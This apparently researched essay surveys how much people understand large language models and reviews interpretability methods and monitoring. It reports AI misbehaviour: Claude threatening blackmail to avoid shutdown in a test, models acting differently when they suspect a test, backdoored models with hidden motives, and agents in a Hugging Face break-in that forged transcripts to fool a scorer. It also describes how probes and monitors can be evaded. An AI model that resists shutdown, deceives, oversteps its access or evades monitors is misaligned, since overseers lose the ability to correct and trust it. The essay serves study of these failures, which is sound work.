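| Kind of understanding | What people know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Design and training | The developer has the code, the training text and the settings | What most of the text says, since nobody could read it all |
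| Why training works so well | How the loss falls as models grow | Why a lower loss brings the abilities it does |
| Learned mechanisms | Some features and circuits | Most of the computation |
| Reason for one output | Every multiplication, and in a few cases the main steps | The reason, in the great majority of cases |
| Behaviour in new situations | What the model has done in tests and in use | How far that record applies to unfamiliar tasks |

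"Nobody understands it" is false for a model's design and training, though outsiders may know little about either. Even the developer can't have read all the training data, because reading a trillion tokens at 250 words a minute without a break would take more than 5,000 years. The claim is close to true for the mechanisms a model learns and the reasons it produces particular outputs.

Researchers only partly understand why training works. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, given enough text and computing power. The loss is roughly proportional to *N* to the power of −0.076, where *N* is the number of weights, so a model ten times as large has a loss about 16% lower. This trend is useful for forecasting average error, but it doesn't explain why the loss falls or predict which new abilities will come with the lower loss. SignalFire also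 mentions a theorem that a network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes, if the layer is wide enough. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that they will work on text outside the training data. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) quotes Amodei as replying "we still don't know" when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why adding data and computing power works.

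### “We know how LLMs work”

Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at the online publication Tech Policy Press, thinks that talk of black boxes makes models seem more mysterious than they are. "We know how LLMs work," Salvaggio writes, because "they associate words in a vast vector space". This space is the set of possible lists of numbers that a model can use to represent words, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. But Salvaggio says it remains unclear how a model infers particular correlations from its training data, and later concedes that "We don't know how the neural nets process all that math".

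His main example is Anthropic's test of its model Claude Opus 4. The testers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails in which an engineer planned to shut it down, with hints that the engineer was having an affair. Claude threatened blackmail in 84% of its replies. Salvaggio argues that this isn't mysterious, because the testers had left only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and the model produced text to suit the scenario. He explains another test the same way. Anthropic's researchers told Claude to "act boldly" in service of its values, then gave it documents about a fictional drug trial, and Claude wrote emails reporting fraud.

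Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", after a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, similarly describe the models as stitching words together by statistics without grasping their meaning.

But continuing text according to statistical patterns is the task a network is trained to do, and it could do that task in many ways. In the suitcase sentence, a network that tracks which object goes inside which and one that has memorised the phrase are both following statistical patterns, but they will give different answers about the locker. AlphaZero picks moves that tend to win, but that doesn't explain how it plays chess.

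Salvaggio's explanation of the blackmail also fits too many outcomes. If Claude had accepted the shutdown every time, that would also have been text that suited the scenario. About one in six replies to the same prompt contained no blackmail, and an appeal to statistical patterns doesn't explain why those replies differed. Salvaggio also says that the model did not decide by ethical reasoning. He may be right, but that is a claim about the mechanism, which he agrees nobody can describe.

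His point about the prompt is stronger. Anyone can read the prompt, and it explains much of what happened without any interpretability research, just as a leading question helps explain a witness's answer. His objection also refutes the broadest version of the claim, since people do know what the models are trained to do and what operations they perform.

### Aspirin, steam engines and yeast

Medicine has plenty of precedents for the lack of understanding that Amodei called "unprecedented". The official information for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Anaesthetists put millions of people to sleep every year, but researchers still haven't settled how the drugs produce unconsciousness. Tricyclic antidepressants seem to help with depression and nerve pain, and pharmacologists have only hypotheses about why, according to the Future of Life Institute,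 an AI-risk nonprofit. Steam engines also ran for decades before anyone developed thermodynamics.

The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain says that people who accept answers without looking for the theory behind them run up an "intellectual debt". In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), he wrote that machine learning at its best gives answers "as succinct and impenetrable as those of a Magic 8-Ball", a fortune-telling toy, except that they appear to be consistently right. Taking on this debt can be sensible, just as borrowing money can. Few patients would refuse an effective drug just because nobody can explain how it works.

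Aspirin shows how an explanation can follow decades of use. Chemists at Bayer made the drug in 1897. Space Daily dates the explanation to the 1970s, after the pharmacologist John Vane had shown that aspirin stops the body producing prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation. Others date it to 1995, when researchers published the structure of the enzyme that aspirin disables. Both dates are defensible because each marks a stage in understanding the drug, and doctors could use Vane's finding without waiting for the enzyme's structure.

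Because of this debt, nobody knows where the method will fail. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image recogniser then classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Nobody could have predicted this from the program's excellent record on ordinary photographs.

These precedents are not exact. Chemists knew the structure of the aspirin molecule but didn't understand the human body, which nobody had designed. With a language model, people don't understand the product itself. That difference is the best defence of Amodei's phrase, but breeding is a counterexample. Farmers bred new kinds of wheat and dog while knowing nothing about genes, and brewers kept and reused yeast for thousands of years before anyone established that it was alive. They too shaped a product by selecting for results and couldn't explain how it worked.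 So "unprecedented" is accurate only if language models are compared with ordinary software rather than with technology in general.

The circumstances may still be new, and Space Daily points to generality and speed. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions after trials on people who have them, whereas a company releases a single model for writing, programming, medicine, law and research, and no set of trials could cover everything people will do with it. Rapid development leaves less time for problems to emerge before millions of people depend on the product, and it means the product keeps changing. Research on aspirin could accumulate for a century because the molecule was the same in 1995 as in 1897. Anthropic published its feature research on one version of Claude and, ten months later, its circuit tracing on another.

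Autonomy is probably the most important difference. A drug can have unexpected effects, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 looked for another way to reach their goal when the first one failed, which no drug does. On the other hand, researchers can experiment on a model far more freely than anyone studying aspirin in 1920 could on a patient, so this gap in understanding may be easier to close than most.

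### Could the models be beyond understanding?

Everything so far concerns what people don't understand about AI now. Some people make the much stronger claim that nobody could ever understand it, and they have two main arguments.

A network may use concepts that humans lack. A well-known sign of this is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. In a talk reported by Physics World, the physicist Schwartz suggested that people may be unable to solve certain old problems in physics, just as cats will never understand chess. Schwartz used the number of weights in a model as a stand-in for its intelligence and said that number was growing about tenfold a year.

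The comparison with cats shows that some minds have limits, but not where human limits lie. People can write down a position, invent a notation for it or ask a computer to test a guess, which a cat can't do, and they have used such aids to understand many things that no one could hold in their head. The number of weights in a network is also a poor guide to whether people can understand it, because a larger network doesn't have to use stranger concepts than a smaller one.

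The other argument is that there may be no explanation short enough for anyone to grasp. Mathematics gives this some support. There are 2ⁿ different files of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one file in a thousand can be shortened by that much. If a model's weights were like a typical file, even the shortest full description of them would be about as long as the weights.

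Trained weights differ from a typical file, however, because training adjusts them to fit language and the world, both of which are full of regularities. A useful explanation can also leave things out, as the chemist's account of a gas does. And a long description can be easy to understand. A telephone directory has no short summary, but people can understand how it works and look up any number. If much of a model consists of separately stored facts, its length is no more of an obstacle than the directory's. The argument is strongest when a single output depends on a huge number of parts and none of them can be left out, but nobody has shown how often that happens in language models.

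### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and five colleagues tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes how they searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that human players don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

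The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, assuming that the stronger one had learned something late and difficult. AlphaZero looks ahead through many possible lines of play. For each position, the researchers compared the activations along the line it preferred, *z*⁺, with those along a worse line, *z*⁻. To find a candidate concept, they looked for a list of numbers *v* such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Of the lists that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, so that most entries would be zero.

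To check whether each candidate concept could be taught, they then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested that version on other positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check for novelty, they measured whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept more accurately from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest. They already had evidence that there was something new to find. In one late layer, the activations covered 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games.

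Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
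| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Applying the usual formula to their breakdown by concept gives a standard error of at least 0.3, but even then the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

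In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and only then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened the shelter around the opponent's king, so in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen (conventionally worth nine points) for a bishop and a knight (worth six together) and come out ahead. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before training and two afterwards.

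Other concepts were harder. Schut and colleagues describe one that involved gaining space while behind on material. Before training, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle, though not all of the plan behind it, but missed the move in a new puzzle after training. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

The study shows that humans may be able to learn a concept that is absent from human play. This is a direct but limited answer to the argument from alien concepts. The researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidates, so we can't infer from the result what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions from AlphaZero's games, and some of the improvement may have come from a general readiness to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues,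 who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge that possibility but think players of this standard look for odd moves anyway.

It is also unclear how much the players understood of what they could do. The researchers could describe the bishop concept only loosely, and admitted that it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues.

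### Correct answers that nobody can follow

Mathematicians faced a version of this problem in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and released the proof as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. The organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the proof the next day. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no paper to explain the proof, which would run to about 60,000 pages.

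De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, respond by redefining a proof as something that has to give people insight and understanding. On the ordinary definition the hypothesis is proved, and it would be more accurate for them to complain that mathematicians don't yet know why it is true. The proof's length doesn't show that they never will, since Alpöge said he had made no effort to keep it short and bet that most of it was unnecessary.

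Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen who uses AI to design experiments, fears that physics is heading the same way. Newsroom America reports that he expects computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". He considers such solutions unacceptable because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles.

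*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes how software from Krenn's group, in work with two other physicists, produced more than a dozen designs for detectors of gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes and neutron stars send out. In theory, the designs are more sensitive than those that hundreds of researchers had developed over decades. The physicists could calculate that the designs would work, but after half a year of analysis they still could not see the general idea behind them.

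Krenn's group was puzzled by the design of an instrument, not by the inside of a network. Somebody could understand every step a program took to find such a design and still not see why the design works, so even complete success in interpretability would not remove his worry. Half a year is also short compared with the decades it took to explain aspirin, so the case is evidence that such a design is hard to understand, not that understanding it is impossible.

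Krenn's group has understood other computer-generated designs better. In 2017 it used one to discover a new way to entangle photons, although such designs usually took weeks to understand. Later the group wrote a program called Theseus, which represents an optical experiment as a graph and removes whatever isn't needed. The group immediately saw the underlying structure of one of Theseus's solutions and could extend it to more complicated cases.

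For Theseus they borrowed a definition from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's typical consequences without doing exact calculations. The same standard suits a language model. Someone who understood how the model handles the suitcase sentence could predict what it would do with the locker sentence without running it.

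David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, doesn't share Krenn's priorities. He told Malone, in *AI's black box problem*, that he thinks reproducing a result matters more than interpreting the model behind it. Somebody can learn whether a detector will work by reproducing the result, but would need more than that to design the next one without the model.

Krenn doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. Krenn and Champion point out that people learn from one another by talking, without examining each other's neurons, and they propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain a discovery, answer questions and set exercises. The exercises would matter most, because a fluent explanation could be wrong or leave physicists only feeling that they had understood. Physicists who could predict how an altered detector would behave would have learned something real. When they wrote, Krenn and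 Champion had seen no practical attempt to build a Teacher AI.

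## What “we can see inside it” rests on

Anthropic writes on its research page that its techniques allow it to "understand models' inner workings in plain language". A claim like that can mean that researchers can detect that a concept is present in a model's activations, edit the activations to change what the model does, trace the steps behind one answer, or rule out that the model contains something harmful, such as a hidden aim. Researchers have made much more progress on detecting and editing than on tracing, and almost none on ruling out harmful content.

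| Achievement | In the suitcase sentence | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A pattern of activation appears when the text is about containers | The pattern appears with the concept and not without it, on new kinds of text too |
| Editing | Weakening the pattern makes "small" less likely | The change is the predicted one, and random edits of the same size do not produce it |
| Tracing | The model works out that the trophy goes into the suitcase, then chooses "small" | Altering each step changes the later ones as predicted, and little of the computation is left over |
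| Ruling out | The model never just completes the common phrase "suitcase was too small" | The search would nearly always have found such a shortcut, even on sentences nobody thought to test |

Even detection is easy to get wrong. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many points that some matched by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers have a similar problem. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers can check whether an explanation of a trained network means anything by running the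 same method on a random one.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, mentions another failure. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, that seemed to stand for one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts.

Even a reliable detector doesn't show what the model is doing with the concept. A model has to represent deception to summarise a crime novel, and it may also represent deception when it is about to lie. Henry, who builds probes (simple formulas that recognise a concept from activations), writes that they detect the presence of concepts, not intent.

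Editing gives better evidence about what a pattern does, but not every pattern that researchers can detect is useful for editing. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Researchers can also steer a model without tracing how the edit produces its effect.

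### Sparse autoencoders, and a test they lost

Anthropic used sparse autoencoders for its feature research in 2023 and 2024. Given a list of activations *x*, a sparse autoencoder calculates a strength *f* for each of its features, with nothing below zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the features' patterns, *d*, in those proportions:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training makes the following total as small as possible:

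|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The squared term penalises a poor copy. The sum of strengths penalises using many features at once, and the number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a network has only two neurons and the autoencoder has three features with these patterns: luggage (1, 0), size (0, 1) and sport (0.7, 0.7). A prompt about a trophy produces the activations (1.4, 1.4). The autoencoder can rebuild these exactly from luggage and size at a strength of 1.4 each, or from sport alone at a strength of 2. Training penalises total strength, so it favours sport at 2 over luggage and size at 2.8, even if the network had really combined luggage with size. The penalty is based on a reasonable guess about how networks store concepts, which may be wrong.

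Researchers name the features by reading the passages that activate them most strongly. In 2023 Anthropic turned 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, and by May 2024 it was extracting up to 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers got Claude to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge by setting the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded level. An edit that large shows that the feature can affect Claude's answers, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary levels.

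Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues from the team reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that the method had done badly on practical tasks, including recognising prompts with harmful intent. For that task, the team compared detectors that used a few of the autoencoders' features with an ordinary probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. The team had expected the feature-based detectors to work better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, because a person could understand what each feature stood for, but they generally did worse. The method also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

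The same team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had been judging its autoencoders by how closely they rebuilt the activations with a given number of features. The team didn't know how close the match had to be for any particular purpose, so it learned little from better scores. It cut back the research, though it still considered the method powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers had used autoencoders to find that models represent whether they know facts about the person or thing in a question.

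Anthropic has kept using sparse autoencoders, and called them "a valuable tool" in the June 2026 issue of its updates. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The two companies disagree less than this suggests. An auditor who doesn't know what may be wrong with a model needs a list of possible problems, which a sparse autoencoder supplies. A probe usually works better for an auditor who already knows what to watch for.

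### Attribution graphs worked on about a quarter of prompts

In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that tried to go from listing a model's concepts to tracing the steps between them. Anthropic described it in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen and colleagues and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey and colleagues. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram with arrows that show how much each feature contributed to other features and to the answer.

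To draw one, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of features that take their input from one layer and can add to the output of any later layer. They then run the original model on a prompt, record which features are active, and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the neurons' output. They also copy the attention pattern (how much each token drew on each earlier one) from that run and hold it fixed.

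With all this held fixed, one feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If the feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and its connection to the feature for "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5 (both numbers are invented), it contributes 2. The researchers discard the small contributions, group similar features by hand and interpret what remains.

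The last step is to test the interpretation on the original model. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that Claude used the state as an intermediate step rather than relying on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

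Tracing can also show that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. The prompts were short, and the researchers chose them, so the share could well be lower in ordinary use. A person needed hours to interpret a graph, even for a few dozen words.

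The graph also takes the attention pattern as fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to some words more than others. In the suitcase sentence, the model might use attention to work out which object goes into which. A graph could then show that "suitcase" influenced "small" but not how the model worked that out. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the method to a case where its answers could be checked, which nobody can do for most of what a large model does.

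### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a method called the Jacobian lens. It gives a quick reading of any activation as a ranked list of words, but doesn't trace steps. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly.

For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to one token's list of numbers would alter the model's final lists, for that token and all later ones. They average the resulting tables over many positions in a thousand prompts. If *h* is the list at the chosen layer, the table is

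*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

For the smallest GPT-2, each layer's table would have 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. Multiplying an activation by *J* estimates its usual effect on the final list. The model's own scoring step then turns that estimate into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Because of the averaging, the ranking reflects what the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, and leaves out how the model is using it in this prompt.

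Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it wrote the numbers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

The researchers also edited these representations. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which Claude had to continue a Spanish passage or answer a question that depended on the passage's language. After the edit, Claude answered "Victor Hugo", a French writer, but still continued the passage in good Spanish. Claude therefore seems to use one route for writing in a language and another for reasoning about it, and the edit affected only the reasoning.

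Gurnee and colleagues then tested their account by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding patterns undid most of the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a suggestive list of words, because they used their account to predict a result that would otherwise have been surprising.

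The lens still captures only part of what a model computes. It finds concepts that correspond to a single token, while many important ones need several. In roughly the first third of the model, its readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete, and they found that most of the model's features lie outside the set of representations it can read. The Spanish passage shows why this matters for finding hidden behaviour. If a model can write fluent Spanish by a route the edit didn't touch, it may be able to do other things by such routes too.

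Outsiders have had mixed results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares the lens with an older and simpler method, the logit lens, which scores a middle layer's numbers as if they were the final ones. The older method did better on all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and on 22 of 23 in the next size up. GPT-2 is much smaller than Claude, so this doesn't refute the findings on Sonnet 4.5, but it casts doubt on how generally the lens works. Anthropic acknowledged in its October update that some token positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings.

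### Translating activations into sentences

A ranked list of words still needs interpreting. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that produces whole sentences, which it calls a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how it uses three copies of the same model:

1. Researchers freeze one copy and take activations from it.
2. A second copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
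3. A third copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original activation. The idea is that a description with enough information to rebuild the activation must have captured what was in it.

That is a reasonable idea, but the reward depends on the reconstruction, so the description only has to be useful to another copy of the model. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) state in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly encourage descriptions to be faithful or even interpretable. But they found that descriptions became more informative over training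 in all three models they measured.

Anthropic used the tool to look for signs that Claude recognised it was being tested without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions contained these signs 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website, from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their conversations.

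The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that the tool doesn't report a test for every text it is given. But those conversations differ from programming tests in many ways, and the tool may partly be reacting to text that looks artificial. Real programming work would be a better comparison.

Anthropic also tested the tool on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, including adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor had to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in fewer than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools.

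The descriptions can be false. One described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. Anyone can catch this mistake by reading the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an independent analysis, adds that the descriptions depend on which layer researchers examine. It also points out that researchers changed Claude's output by editing descriptions in particular examples, which is evidence about those examples and not a complete reading of Claude's thoughts.

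The tool also requires a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. At 300 tokens per activation, describing one layer's activations for a 10,000-token transcript would require generating three million tokens. Anthropic considered this impractical for long transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training. The Jacobian lens requires much less compute. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that running it as a monitor takes almost no compute if it checks for a small set of words.

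### How much a clean result proves

The best-known practical success came before either tool. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. Henry, summarising Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests), writes that Claude misbehaved in none of them but said it suspected a test in more than 80%. Researchers looked for patterns that might represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing simple sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

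When the researchers subtracted such a pattern from the activations, Claude mentioned tests less often. With some patterns it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though with most the rate was between 0% and 5%. Subtracting random patterns had neither effect, which showed that the edit itself was not just disrupting the model. The researchers had thus obtained information that the ordinary test had missed.

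They did this without tracing how Claude recognised a test or why that changed its behaviour, and explanations for the change differ. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Claude as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded Claude of its principles. The edit is consistent with both explanations, but they have very different implications for how far to trust Claude when it doesn't suspect a test.

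The experiment also did not rule out anything worse. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, says that interpretability can demonstrate that a model is misaligned (has aims its developers did not intend), "but failure to do so tells us little" (Henry, 2026, in *Whatever the Odds*).

A calculation shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that an audit finds such an aim 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Fifteen per cent is the top of the range in Anthropic's auditing exercise. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is

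(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

The clean result reduces the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to 8.6%. An audit that found 95% of hidden aims would reduce it to about 0.6%. Repeating the weaker audit would help, unless it kept failing for the same reason, such as a concept the tool cannot represent.

Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth for a real model. Researchers can measure how often an audit finds problems they planted, but an aim that developed during ordinary training may look different inside the network. A model may also learn to evade the detector. Henry cites Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though only when they had access to the probe or controlled the model's training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would similarly teach it to satisfy the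 reader.

Companies can combine interpretability with other evidence, but that hasn't yet produced a confident result either. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the report itself.

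### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Until recently, developers could put up with weak tools because the models wrote so much down. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents. They worked largely from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI said it was no longer available.

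The transcripts were useful but not entirely trustworthy. The agents believed that a scorer would read them and had researched how to forge, edit or delete them. METR found successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. So in this case, reading the text would probably have been enough to warn them.

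Reading a model's written reasoning may not remain enough to monitor it, because a model can reason without writing, as Claude did when it connected Dallas to Austin without writing "Texas". In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

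A model that can solve a harder problem silently can also plan something unwanted silently, whether or not it intends to hide the plan. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer*, published on 2 December 2026, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

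### Two teams give up the complete account

As the need to understand AI systems grew, the two best-known interpretability teams moved away from their most ambitious goal. DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer. It was disappointed with the results of this research, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that use tools and reason at length.

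*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes several obstacles to explaining a network completely. Networks store concepts in overlapping patterns, some of them spread across layers. When researchers switch off one part to see what it does, other parts may compensate and hide its role. An agent's behaviour also depends on randomly chosen tokens and on replies from people and tools, so a complete explanation has to cover much more than one pass through the network. The team doesn't rule out overcoming these obstacles with more time and money. Its leader, Neel Nanda, sounds less hopeful in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, who summarises Nanda's view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

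The team now judges its research by whether it helps with a specific task, such as discovering a goal other researchers have hidden in a model. This guards against explanations that are satisfying but wrong. One researcher, responding to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* online, objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had only pursued plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The two disagree about whether partial understanding can make powerful AI acceptably safe. If it can't, an approach with steady practical results could still fail.

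Anthropic's team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This had proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Besides the decline in readable reasoning, Lindsey cites recent cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the causes, Anthropic often had to work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team continues some basic research on how models reason and how training in one situation affects behaviour in others.

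Work on translating activations into text has made better progress, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools. These white-box monitors can raise an alert even if the model has written nothing suspicious. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they supplement monitors that read the model's text and actions. This is sensible, because the translations can be false and the Jacobian lens misses most features. A monitor that catches some cases the others miss is worth having, provided nobody takes the lack of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

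OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own staff's use of its models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "layer 0" of a system that also has a model to review activity, agents to investigate it and people to respond.

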